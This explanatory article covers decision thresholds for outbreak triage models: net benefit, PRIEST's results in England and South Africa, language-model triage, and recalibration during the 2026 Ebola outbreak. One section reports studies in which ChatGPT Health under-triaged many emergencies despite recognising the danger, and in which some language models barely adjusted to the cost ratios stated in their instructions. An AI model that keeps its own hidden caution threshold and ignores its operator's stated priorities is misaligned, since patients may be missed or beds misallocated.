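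Small gaps on the graph can also matter. At 10:1, a gap of one per 1,000 patients is hard to see on a scale that runs to 100, but it is equivalent to ten false alarms. Rousson and Zumbrunn therefore recommend adding a second net benefit for the patients whom the model leaves untreated. In the Framingham data, this made a difference between two models visible at break-even probabilities from about 10%, whereas the usual graph showed it only from about 20%.

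### When a model does harm

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes a model as clinically harmful if its net benefit at any threshold is below that of the better default. Poor calibration can cause this even when the model ranks patients well. Suppose again that the cohort model's predictions are only a third of the true risks, which leaves its AUROC at 0.90. At 60:1, the hospital then flags only the 220 patients above the middle cut-off and gets a net benefit of 82.8, less than the 85 it would get by flagging everyone.

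Errors of this size occur in practice. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, tested COVID-19 models on 411 patients at University College Hospital in London. Two of the models both had an AUROC of 0.74, but the one predicting death overestimated the odds by a factor of almost three on average, while the one predicting deterioration underestimated them by about 40%.

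A quick check is to find the cut-off that does the least total harm in the data and compare it with the break-even probability. For the ovarian cancer model at 9:1, Van Calster and colleagues found that a cut-off of 6% did the least harm, below the break-even probability of 10%. A lower cut-off is expected when a model underestimates risk.

### What net benefit leaves out

The main limitation of net benefit is that it is calculated as if there were a place for every flagged patient. A hospital near capacity should instead compare models by realized net benefit, which accounts for the limited number of places.

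Net benefit also counts every flagged severe patient equally, including those whom no treatment would save and those whom doctors would have spotted anyway. Comparing a model with "flag no one" is therefore too weak a test in most hospitals, because doctors already decide whom to admit. A model has to improve on their decisions to be worth using.

Chance can also make the comparison less certain. If a study includes 100 severe patients and the model finds 85, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 0.78 and 0.92. That uncertainty alone changes the net benefit by about seven in either direction.

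### PRIEST in English ambulances and South African hospitals

Two studies have made this comparison for PRIEST, the COVID-19 score from British emergency departments, with opposite results. Both used the cut-off that Goodacre and colleagues suggested, which flags anyone with more than four points.

Marincowitz, Sutton and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic accuracy of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19*, applied the score to the records of 7,549 adults whom Yorkshire ambulance crews attended in spring 2020. Of these, 17.6% died or needed organ support within 30 days. The score flagged 66% of patients, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.41. The crews had taken 65% to hospital, and their decisions had a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.39. Had the crews followed the score, they would have taken about as many people to hospital, but more of those who deteriorated.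 About 2% of the patients left at home would have deteriorated, compared with 8% of those the crews actually left.

*External validation of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19* tested the same cut-off on 446,084 adults at seven emergency departments in South Africa's Western Cape. A similar outcome (death, intensive care, or breathing support in the emergency department) occurred in 3.45% of patients. PRIEST had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.64, and 8% of the patients it flagged had the outcome. Doctors working without a score had a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.88, and 18% of the patients they admitted had the outcome.

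For intensive care alone, PRIEST had a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.63 in South Africa, and fewer than one in 100 flagged patients went to intensive care. These figures can't fairly be compared with the doctors' results, which look better but are for the combined outcome.

Neither study reported net benefit, so the next table gives estimates per 1,000 patients at 10:1, calculated from each study's sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Of the rival scores, CRB-65 is for pneumonia, PMEWS is for pandemic influenza, and TEWS is the early warning score that South African hospitals use routinely.

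| Rule | England: sensitivity / specificity | England: net benefit | South Africa: sensitivity / specificity | South Africa: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIEST | 0.97 / 0.41 | 122 | 0.83 / 0.64 | −6 |
| CRB-65 | 0.89 / 0.54 | 119 | 0.61 / 0.78 | 0 |
| PMEWS | 0.98 / 0.34 | 118 | 0.86 / 0.55 | −14 |
| WHO algorithm | 0.98 / 0.31 | 116 | 0.84 / 0.43 | −26 |
| NEWS2 | 0.96 / 0.30 | 111 | 0.90 / 0.41 | −26 |
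| TEWS | not tested | | 0.75 / 0.46 | −26 |
| Quick COVID-19 Severity Index | not tested | | 0.45 / 0.93 | 9 |
| Staff decisions | 0.84 / 0.39 | 98 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 15 |
| Flag everyone | 1 / 0 | 94 | 1 / 0 | −62 |

In England, all five scores did better than the crews when a miss was counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm. PRIEST did better than the crews at any ratio, because it had higher sensitivity and specificity. Which score is best, however, depends on the ratio. Marincowitz and colleagues suggest that CRB-65 might suit services short of resources, and on these figures it is better than PRIEST if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

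In South Africa, no score beat the doctors when a missed patient was counted as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and most did more harm than admitting nobody. Using PRIEST would have identified about 900 more of the patients with the outcome than the doctors did, but also led to about 100,000 more unnecessary admissions. PRIEST would be the better choice only if a missed patient were considered at least roughly 110 times as bad as a false alarm.

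The two comparisons are biased in opposite directions. Some English patients stayed at home by choice or because crews judged that hospital would not be in their interest. If one of them died, the study counted a miss against the crew, which makes the scores look better than they are. In South Africa, the records left out most deaths at home, so the doctors probably missed more patients than the study counted. The outcome also included treatments that doctors themselves start, which favours their decisions.

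The South African result still looks robust. At a weighting of 10:1, unrecorded deaths at home could reverse it only if about 8,000 occurred among patients whom PRIEST would have flagged but doctors sent home. The study recorded 11,142 deaths in total.

### Why the same cut-off worked in one place and failed in the other

PRIEST ranked patients almost equally well in both countries, with an AUROC of 0.83 in England and 0.82 in South Africa. The biggest difference was prevalence. At the English prevalence, the score's South African sensitivity and specificity would have given a net benefit of about 117 instead of −6. With its English sensitivity of 0.97, the score's net benefit in South Africa would have been even lower, about −23, because the lower specificity that goes with that sensitivity would have produced many more false alarms. The drop in sensitivity therefore doesn't explain why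 the score was a poor choice there.

Sensitivity fell and specificity rose because South African patients, many of them only mildly ill, tended to score lower, so fewer passed the cut-off. Their average age was 44, compared with 60 in the English ambulance study. On arrival, 92% needed no extra oxygen, compared with 68% in the British hospitals where PRIEST was developed.

Missing information probably lowered the scores further. South African staff don't routinely record a patient's usual level of activity, which can add several points. Leaving this item out did not change the AUROC in the English data, so its absence may have little effect on how the score ranks patients. But a cut-off of four points is harder to reach when fewer items can add points.

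Raising the cut-off by one point helped only partly. *External validation of triage tools* recommends the higher cut-off as the closest match to the doctors' decisions, and the share of unflagged patients who had the outcome was similar, at about 1%. But using it would still have meant admitting 27.9% of patients, while doctors admitted 14.7%. At 10:1, its net benefit would have been about 1, compared with the doctors' 15. The doctors also admitted fewer people when hospitals were overwhelmed, and a fixed cut-off can't adjust to capacity.

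Marincowitz, Hodkinson and colleagues (2023), in *LMIC-PRIEST*, then built a new score from measurements that South African staff already take. They tested it on later patients in the Western Cape and on the original British ones. Here are the results for one cut-off, more than five points, with net benefit at 10:1 calculated from their figures:

| Patients | Prevalence | AUROC | Sensitivity / specificity | Net benefit per 1,000 | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
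|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, development | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 2 | −55 |
| South Africa, Omicron wave | 2.0% | 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.68 | −16 | −78 |
| Britain, first wave | 22.1% | 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.43 | 164 | 143 |

The cut-off helped in one of the last two groups and did harm in the other, even though the AUROC was the same in both. The predicted risks were too high in the Omicron wave, especially for sicker patients, and too low in Britain. Using a local score therefore doesn't remove the need to recalibrate it or reset the cut-off, as Marincowitz and colleagues acknowledge.

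They see more promise in using a very low cut-off to send some patients home without a full assessment. In the Omicron wave, 29% of patients scored two or less, and the score missed about 4% of those who later had the outcome. A false alarm here leads to an unnecessary doctor's assessment rather than an occupied bed. Compared with assessing everyone, the cut-off avoids about 390 unnecessary assessments for each patient missed. It could be worth using in a crowded department if a miss is less than 390 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, but many doctors would probably say a miss is worse than that.

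### How good the wider evidence is

PRIEST is one of the better-studied models. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a running review of COVID-19 models, with a final version published in 2022. It assessed 606 prognostic models or tests of them. Of these, 545 had a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look better than it was, while 32 had an unclear risk and 29 a low one. The most common faults were too few patients (67%) and a poor or incomplete evaluation of performance (56%).

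Even among the studies with a low risk of bias, AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on new patients. Wynants and colleagues named PRIEST and the 4C Deterioration model among the few that performed adequately. A low risk of bias means that the researchers did the study well, but the cut-off may still not suit another hospital, as the South African results for PRIEST show.

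Gupta and colleagues tested 22 models on patients in London, in one of the few such tests to use decision curves. No model had a consistently higher net benefit than oxygen level alone for predicting deterioration, or age alone for predicting death. They recalibrated every model to the London patients before drawing the curves, so a hospital using the published versions would probably have done worse. A test on 411 patients at one hospital can't rule out a modest advantage for some models, but a developer should have to show that a complicated model predicts better than a finger-clip oxygen reading.

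Papers on later models report more, but not always enough. In *Development and Validation of a Robust and Interpretable Early Triaging Support System*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues used data from 5,945 patients at 19 South Korean hospitals and reported an AUROC of 0.937, along with calibration and decision curves. They chose among 360 combinations of inputs and algorithms partly by their results in the validation hospitals, so the AUROC is probably somewhat optimistic. They also excluded 2,848 patients with missing data, but triage nurses have to assess such patients too.

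Their predicted risks differed from the observed ones by about four percentage points on average. That error is small for a patient with a 60% risk, but near a cut-off of 9.1% it would mean a true risk between 5% and 13%. The hospital could then be acting on a ratio of 19:1 or 7:1 while believing it was 10:1.

The most recent overview, Ashour and El-Banna (2026), covers triage in general, not only outbreaks. It includes 27 studies of AI and other digital triage published from 2010 to 2025. Four studies of adults in emergency departments gave a pooled AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI models had an AUROC 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative.

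Ashour and El-Banna then projected that, in practice, such models might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. If the low ends of the two ranges occur together, and likewise the high ends, there would be between three and four false alarms for each extra patient found. That would be well worth accepting at 10:1, where one missed case counts as much as ten false alarms. The least favourable combination, 120 false alarms for 12 patients, would have equal benefit and harm.

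These numbers are projected scenarios that depend on assumed cut-offs and prevalence, and the reviewers found that many studies reported neither results at specific cut-offs nor calibration. A real score can depart widely from such a projection. In the South African data, PRIEST would have missed about 20 fewer patients per 10,000 than the doctors did, well within the projected range, but it would have raised about 2,300 more false alarms. The projection is a good enough reason to run trials of AI triage, but it is a weak basis for deciding how many beds would be needed under AI triage.

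### What a validation report must show

Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome. A hospital choosing a model for an outbreak needs somewhat more, because it has to apply its own cost ratio to its own patients. It should look for:

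1. The decision that a flag leads to, and the range of cost ratios the researchers considered reasonable before they saw the results. None of the trauma tools that Fuller, Holt and colleagues reviewed stated its intended balance.
2. A description of everyone whom staff assessed, including those they sent home, with dates, ages, condition on arrival and prevalence.
3. Results for death and for intensive care separately as well as together, and a search for deaths outside hospital.
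4. The number of severe patients. Gupta and colleagues cite 100 as the recommended minimum.
5. How often each input was missing and what the model does then. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study in low- and middle-income countries, left out models whose inputs were absent from its data or more than 80% missing. A hospital that can't take a measurement at triage should rule out models that need it.
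6. The AUROC with its margin of error, as a measure of ranking only.
7. A calibration plot that is easy to read near the cut-off, for all patients and for groups such as older people or ethnic minorities. A statistical test of calibration is no substitute, because a small study can pass it simply by having too little data to detect a problem.
8. The predicted risks of severe and non-severe patients, plotted separately, so that readers can see how many patients lie close to the cut-off.
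9. The numbers of true positives, false positives, misses and correctly unflagged patients at every cut-off a hospital might choose. With these, anyone can recalculate net benefit for another ratio or prevalence.
10. A decision curve that compares the model with flagging everyone, flagging no one, the decisions staff already make, and the best single measurement.
11. The number of flags per day beside the number of beds and staff, with realized net benefit if there are more flags than places.
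12. The complete formula or working software. Of the 381 new COVID-19 models that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, 262 came without an equation, which makes it hard for another hospital to check or recalibrate them.

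## Stating the costs when a language model does the triage

PRIEST gives each patient a score, and the hospital decides what score leads to a bed. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and reply that they should go to the emergency department now, without showing a score or using a cut-off that anyone has set. The reply still reflects some balance between missed cases and false alarms, so the model has a hidden cost ratio.

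### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month on 60 written cases. Three physicians judged whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department at once. Each case had 16 versions, which changed details such as race and sex but not the illness, so the test produced 960 answers.

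Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (51.6%) under-triaged the patient, typically by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Among the answers about patients who could safely stay at home, 64.8% recommended more care than necessary.

The 51.6% comes from two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 versions of a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It missed none in 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all six illnesses, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. A journal reviewer also told Ramaswamy and colleagues that the 16 versions added little, because changing the details rarely changed the advice.

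Lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem. One reply about ketoacidosis described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A reply about asthma described the attack as unstable and gave the same advice. Both replies are consistent with a system that identifies the danger but sends patients to hospital only when the risk is very high.

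The form of the question can also affect the answer. The test required the model to answer with one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five other language models an asthma case with and without the four letters. Three chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they could answer freely. The other two were right every time in both formats.

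Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that the format caused its misses. With the original prompts, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 32 versions they tried, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. The wording of a question can evidently change a model's hidden cut-off, so a hospital should test a model with the exact wording it will use.

### How to recover a hidden cost ratio

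Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out cost ratios from models' answers alone. They used the same vignettes and six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. Many language models can work through a problem in text before answering, which developers call reasoning. The researchers ran each model at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total. The method has three steps:

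1. Ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs or what will follow.
2. In a separate conversation, give the same case and ask for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.
3. Across all cases, find the probability at which the decisions switch from no to yes, and convert it to a cost ratio with the break-even formula.

If a model's answers are mostly no when its predicted probability is below 20% and mostly yes above that, they imply that one miss is as bad as four false alarms. Because real decisions don't all change at one exact threshold, Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to them to estimate this ratio. A rule based on each model's probabilities and estimated ratio generally matched 80% to 100% of its decisions.

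The main accuracy test used 576 cases, including the 64 clear emergencies, and excluded cases where physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 48 hours. With high reasoning, the models ranked emergencies above other cases very well, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies and had unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. That 10% is much lower than the 64.8% above because it excludes milder over-triage, such as an unneeded routine appointment.

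With no instructions on how to weigh misses against false alarms, the other model families in the comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and had false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. A model with the lowest of those catch rates and the highest of those false alarm rates would still catch 29 more of the 64 emergencies than ChatGPT Health, while raising 92 more false alarms among the other 512 cases. That is about three extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

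Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an implicit preference against sending people to hospital, not from poor ranking of cases. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain it, because triage based on probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, would have caught more emergencies than the service did at the same false alarm rate. One possible reason is that the service didn't weigh missed emergencies against false alarms in a consistent ratio. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the service, because the version originally tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the service's instructions and safeguards.

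The evidence for good ranking is also weaker than it first appears, because the 576 cases are 16 versions each of 36 vignettes, and only four of those vignettes describe emergencies. When the researchers added the textbook emergencies and the borderline cases, for a total of 1,248 cases, the AUROC with high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. That is still good, but this analysis counted the borderline cases as emergencies, so some of its "misses" are patients for whom physicians would have accepted a visit within two days.

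A recovered ratio describes how a model acts on its own probabilities, which may be wrong, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. A model that underestimates risk gives missed cases less weight in practice than its recovered ratio suggests. This could help explain why ChatGPT Health missed half of the clear emergencies, even though all the recovered ratios favoured safety moderately or strongly when no priorities were stated. A hospital should therefore check a model's decisions against reviewed cases as well as against the model's own probabilities.

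The default ratios also varied with the model and the level of reasoning. A hospital that switches to a newer model, or lowers the reasoning level to save money, may change how many patients it misses without intending to. Products differ too. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that a tool for physicians tended towards caution.

### Putting the ratio in the instructions

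Yamin and colleagues then told the models the cost of each error. For example, the instructions said that a missed emergency cost 10 and an unnecessary visit cost 1, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. The researchers tried seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 and, for each one, inferred the ratio implied by the models' decisions.

| Model and setting | Response to the stated ratio |
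|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, without reasoning | Barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but less than asked, especially at extreme ratios |

GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more emergencies when given a cost ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, with no increase in false alarms. Lowering a cut-off normally adds some false alarms, so this result suggests that the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

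The models that barely adjusted stayed cautious whatever their instructions, which is a serious fault when beds run out. Suppose such a model assessed the cohort of 1,000 and stayed at 30:1 after the hospital asked for 4:1. It would in effect keep using the low cut-off. When staff fill 100 beds in order of arrival, the low cut-off gets far fewer severe patients into them than the high one does.

Claude's weaker response matters less here because it was most noticeable at extreme ratios such as 1:10 and 100:1, which few hospitals would want. But a hospital can't assume that a model asked for 10:1 will apply that ratio. It needs to estimate the ratio from the model's decisions on a batch of test cases and adjust the instruction until those decisions match the ratio it wants.

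### Setting the cut-off outside the model

The alternative is to ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply the cut-off. A model told to use a threshold of 9% still makes the decision itself. Yamin and colleagues tested this instruction too, and it worked about as well as stating the ratio, with similar failures when reasoning was turned off.

Yamin and colleagues set a cut-off outside the model by finding the probability threshold that would have produced the least total harm in cases with known answers. This corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, if the model ranks patients well and the error stays stable. They suggest that a hospital could do this with a modest number of locally reviewed cases.

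A modest number of reviewed cases may not be enough to set a reliable cut-off. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set cut-offs on one group of cases so that no more than 10% of negatives would be false alarms. On new cases, the false alarm rates were 15% and 16%. The new group had only 98 negatives, so chance could explain much of the difference, but a hospital with a small sample faces the same uncertainty. If 10% of its patients are severely ill, the hospital would need to review about 1,000 cases to find 100 severe ones.

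The outside cut-off is the better choice for a hospital that can collect those cases. It applies the same rule to every patient, and staff can change it in minutes and use the probabilities to rank patients when beds are short. Stating the ratio is more useful at the start of an outbreak, before there are outcomes to learn from, or when a member of the public uses a chatbot with no hospital involved. Yamin and colleagues recommend that when no priority is stated, a system should prompt for one or use a declared default that favours safety.

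A hospital should avoid both telling the model how much worse misses are and building that into the cut-off. If the request for a probability mentions that misses are ten times as bad as false alarms, the model may raise its estimate, and a 9.1% cut-off would then count the difference a second time. Yamin and colleagues left the relative harm of the two errors out of the probability question so that the answer would reflect only the medical facts.

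### Models built to return probabilities

A newer type of language model, called a decision model, makes it easier to set the cut-off outside the model. It returns a probability for each answer on a list that the user supplies, rather than writing text. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI. You et al. ran 925 triage decisions through it in under two minutes, for about two cents per thousand decisions.

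Jev's probabilities still need checking. On 135 test decisions, it had the smallest squared error of five models, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. It also identified only 3 of the 37 cases where the right step was to request more information. When You and colleagues asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it identified 36 of the 37 but also wrongly flagged 54 of the other 98 cases as needing more. The separate question added 1.6 unnecessary requests for each additional case found, which is a small burden if a request means one more question to the patient.

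*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev chose the right triage answer only 54% to 56% of the time on a larger set of tests. The best of the 23 models reached 57.5%. Some of these tests asked for one of five urgency levels, which is harder than answering yes or no. On average, about 6% of Jev's answers changed when the researchers relabelled the options, reordered them or asked about each one separately.

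Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined seven similar models that anyone can download. The separate "confidence" figure they return is just the highest probability rescaled, so it adds no information about whether to trust the answer. Asking several questions in one request changed some models' answers. Yes-or-no questions gave well-calibrated probabilities only if the wording defined exactly where "yes" began. A hospital using such a model should therefore ask one question per request and define exactly what counts as an emergency.

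A model can also settle the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to a doctor. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested this for diagnosis on 546 real hospital admissions. With a minimum confidence of 0.70, its system, Decision2Care, settled 49% of the admissions and got 98.5% of those right. The remaining cases were much harder, and the system got about one in four of them wrong, which accounted for 67 of its 71 errors. If a hospital accepted errors in 5% of settled cases, the system could settle 70% of admissions.

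A triage limit based on confidence alone has the same weakness as the Brescia system, because it sends doctors the patients whose risk is near 50% instead of those near the break-even probability. An overall error rate of 5% is also a poor safety limit, because if only 10% of patients are severe, a system could meet it while missing half of the severe cases.

### Real patients and full hospitals

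Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, note that most tests of language models in triage use simulated or selected cases. Vignettes give exact symptoms and often laboratory results, while a frightened patient may leave out the most important symptom or describe it badly.

Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore consider their error rate a likely minimum for real use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can also answer follow-up questions, so the error rate could be higher or lower. They are right in principle, but users can only answer follow-up questions if the model asks them. In a test cited by You and colleagues, chatbots asked for more information in only 33.5% of the replies where they should have.

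The correct answers in the ChatGPT Health vignettes also come from physicians' judgements rather than patient outcomes. A "missed emergency" means that the model rated a case less urgent than the physician panel did, and nobody knows how many such patients would have become critically ill. In an outbreak of a new disease, the panel may be wrong about which early signs are dangerous.

The researchers designed the set of 576 cases so that 11% were emergencies. The share may be much lower among people who consult a chatbot, since someone having a stroke is more likely to call an ambulance. If 11% of cases were emergencies, a model that caught 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 20% would raise 1.7 false alarms for each emergency it found. At a share of 1%, the same model would raise about 21. A model that looked excellent in the test could therefore send many people who don't need emergency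 care to a hospital during an outbreak.

The vignettes also present one patient at a time and give no information about beds, so the hospital itself has to account for a shortage by lowering the stated ratio or raising the outside cut-off. Once the beds are full, staff need the model's probabilities to rank patients who are all fairly ill. This is harder than separating a stroke from a sore throat, and the vignette tests provide little evidence of how well the model does it.

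## Keeping the error balance right during the outbreak

A hospital chooses a cut-off to suit its patients and beds at the time, but both change during an outbreak. The virus evolves, vaccines and earlier infections give people some immunity, and doctors find better treatments. A new telephone advice line or a frightening news report changes who comes to hospital. Any of these can upset the balance between missed cases and false alarms, even if the model stays the same.

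The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Effect on predicted risks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Beds fill or empty | None | Move the cut-off |
| More mildly ill people come in | Still right for each patient | Keep the cut-off and expect more false alarms |
| A milder variant, vaccination or better treatment | Too high | Recalibrate the model |
| A new pathogen, or an input that staff measure differently | Possibly wrong even in their order | Test the model again before relying on it |

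An influx of mildly ill people and a milder variant both lower the share of patients with severe illness. A hospital can't tell the two causes apart from that share alone, so it has to compare predicted risks with outcomes.

### A fall in prevalence from 10% to 2%

Suppose a milder variant cuts the cohort's severe cases from 100 in 1,000 to 20, while the model's sensitivity and specificity at the middle cut-off both stay at 0.85:

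| Per 1,000 patients, middle cut-off | 10% severe | 2% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients found | 85 | 17 |
| Severe patients missed | 15 | 3 |
| False alarms | 135 | 147 |
| False alarms per severe patient found | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| Flags that are correct | 38.6% | 10.4% |
| Net benefit at 10:1 | 71.5 | 2.3 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients were never going to become severely ill. But there are far fewer severe patients, so staff respond to more than five times as many false alarms for each one they find.

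The ratio of 8.6 false alarms per severe case caught is an average over all patients above the middle cut-off, so it can be within a hospital's limit of ten even when that cut-off is too low. About 113 patients now fall between the middle and high cut-offs, and only five of them become severely ill. Their 4.4% risk is below the break-even probability of 9.1%, so the hospital should move to the high cut-off, which raises the net benefit from 2.3 to 8.1. Only a hospital that would tolerate more than about 22 false alarms to catch one severe case should keep the middle cut-off.

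Staff would probably not notice the change from the flags alone, because with ten arrivals a day, the number of flags falls only from 2.2 to 1.6 a day. The change is much clearer in the outcomes. Over three weeks, the old predictions add up to about 15 severe cases, but only about four occur. If the predictions were still right, so few cases would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such periods. A smaller change takes longer to detect, and some outcomes may not be known for 30 days.

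The simplest recalibration adjusts the odds of every prediction by the same factor. In this example, the odds of severe illness fell from 1 in 9 to 1 in 49, so the hospital divides all predicted odds by 5.4. A predicted risk of 14% then becomes 2.9%. The hospital can instead leave the predictions unchanged and raise the cut-off from 9.1% to 35%, which selects the same patients. Doing both would correct for the change twice.

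This method assumes that everyone's odds fell by the same factor. If a vaccine protects older people more than younger ones, the model will also rank patients wrongly, and developers need to add vaccination as an input and refit the model. Refitting requires a much larger number of severe cases. At ten arrivals a day and a prevalence of 2%, one hospital would need about 500 days to record the 100 severe patients that Gupta and colleagues cite as a minimum for testing a model, so hospitals will usually have to pool their records.

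### From early COVID-19 to Omicron

The change from the early COVID-19 waves to Omicron had a similar effect on Marincowitz and colleagues' South African score. As the prevalence of severe illness halved, the score went from about 10 false alarms for each severe patient it found to about 20 at the same cut-off. It also missed a larger share of severe patients.

In the Omicron wave, the virus tended to cause milder illness, more people had been vaccinated or infected before, and the patients who came to hospital may have been different. The records can't fully separate these causes. But the score's predicted risks were too high in that wave, so an influx of mildly ill people can't be the whole explanation.

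A severity model doesn't always need recalibrating when a new wave begins. The 4C models stayed accurate through Britain's second wave, and readjusting them to a few noisy weeks of data could have made them less accurate. Hospitals should check calibration on a schedule and change the model only when its predictions no longer match patient outcomes.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning to missing data and to changes in the patients they assessed. This robustness is useful in an outbreak, but it doesn't show whether about 9% of patients with a predicted risk of 9% still become severely ill.

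### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The Bundibugyo virus outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how quickly conditions can change. On 20 June, allAfrica's *Ebola in DR Congo* (2026) reported more than 780 confirmed cases in the country and some 400 beds. On 11 November, the government announced that cases had passed 11,000 (Associated Press, *Ebola tops 11,000 cases in Congo's deadliest outbreak*, 2026). By 30 November, more than 6,000 people had died (Associated Press, *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks*, 2026).

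The number of beds also increased. allAfrica's *Early Access to Care and Oxygen Decisive for Ebola Patients' Survival* (2026) reports more than 1,600 beds in 50 treatment centres by late September, with plans for over 2,000. Between then and mid-November, the country confirmed about 70 cases a day. If each patient stayed ten days, patients would fill about 700 beds, less than half of the 1,600.

But people who turn out not to have Ebola also need beds while they wait for results. At a centre in Mangina during the country's 2018–20 outbreak, staff kept people whose first test was negative until 72 hours had passed and a second test was also negative. If four such people came in for every confirmed case and each stayed three days, they would need another 840 beds, leaving the country almost none to spare. In that case, faster testing could free more beds than a better severity model.

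National totals also hide local shortages. The 29-bed centre that was full in September is in Butembo, a city of two million people. Polity reported that cases were surging there while the outbreak eased elsewhere. A single national cut-off would have been too low for Butembo or too high for places with free beds.

Oxygen and staff may be tighter limits than beds. WHO's Janet Diaz said in September that oxygen was "unavailable or unreliable" in many health facilities, and that WHO and its partners had trained nearly 400 health workers, according to allAfrica. In June, *Congo’s health workers treat Ebola without pay as WHO seeks resources* (Associated Press, 2026) described staff working unpaid, and *‘We Live With Fear’* (Maxmen, 2026) reported shortages of tests and protective equipment. In November, Médecins Sans Frontières still saw a gap between the money raised and what reached frontline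 workers, according to *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026). A centre with 30 beds and oxygen for ten patients should base its cut-off for oxygen on the ten patients it can supply.

It is unclear whether any treatment centre is using a severity score. A score would add little to the decision to admit someone, because about 48% of confirmed patients have died. If 480 of 1,000 patients would die and a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, admitting everyone would have a net benefit of 428 per 1,000. Using the cohort's model would give 400 at the middle cut-off and 435 at the low one. A score would be more useful for choosing which admitted patients get scarce oxygen or the closest monitoring.

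The most serious missed cases in this outbreak probably occur before triage. Many people die at home because they can't reach a health facility in time, according to Diaz. Cullinan reported that screeners working for the International Organization for Migration found 71 people with Ebola on informal travel routes that authorities did not monitor. Mistrust also keeps people away, and WHO's director-general called it a major barrier in Global Issues' *Ebola treatment capacity expands in DR Congo as WHO issues new guidelines* (2026). If trust improves, more people will come in earlier and look less ill, and a model built on late arrivals could underestimate their risk.

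### Why a model from another Ebola outbreak may not carry over

Of the several models built to predict deaths from Ebola, EPiC, a model for children, has the best external test. Genisca, Butler and colleagues (2022) built it from the records of 579 patients in the 2014–16 West African outbreak and tested it on 74 children from Mangina (*Constructing, validating, and updating machine learning models to predict survival in children*). Its AUROC was 0.77 in the West African group and 0.76 in the Mangina group, with a plausible range from 0.64 to 0.88.

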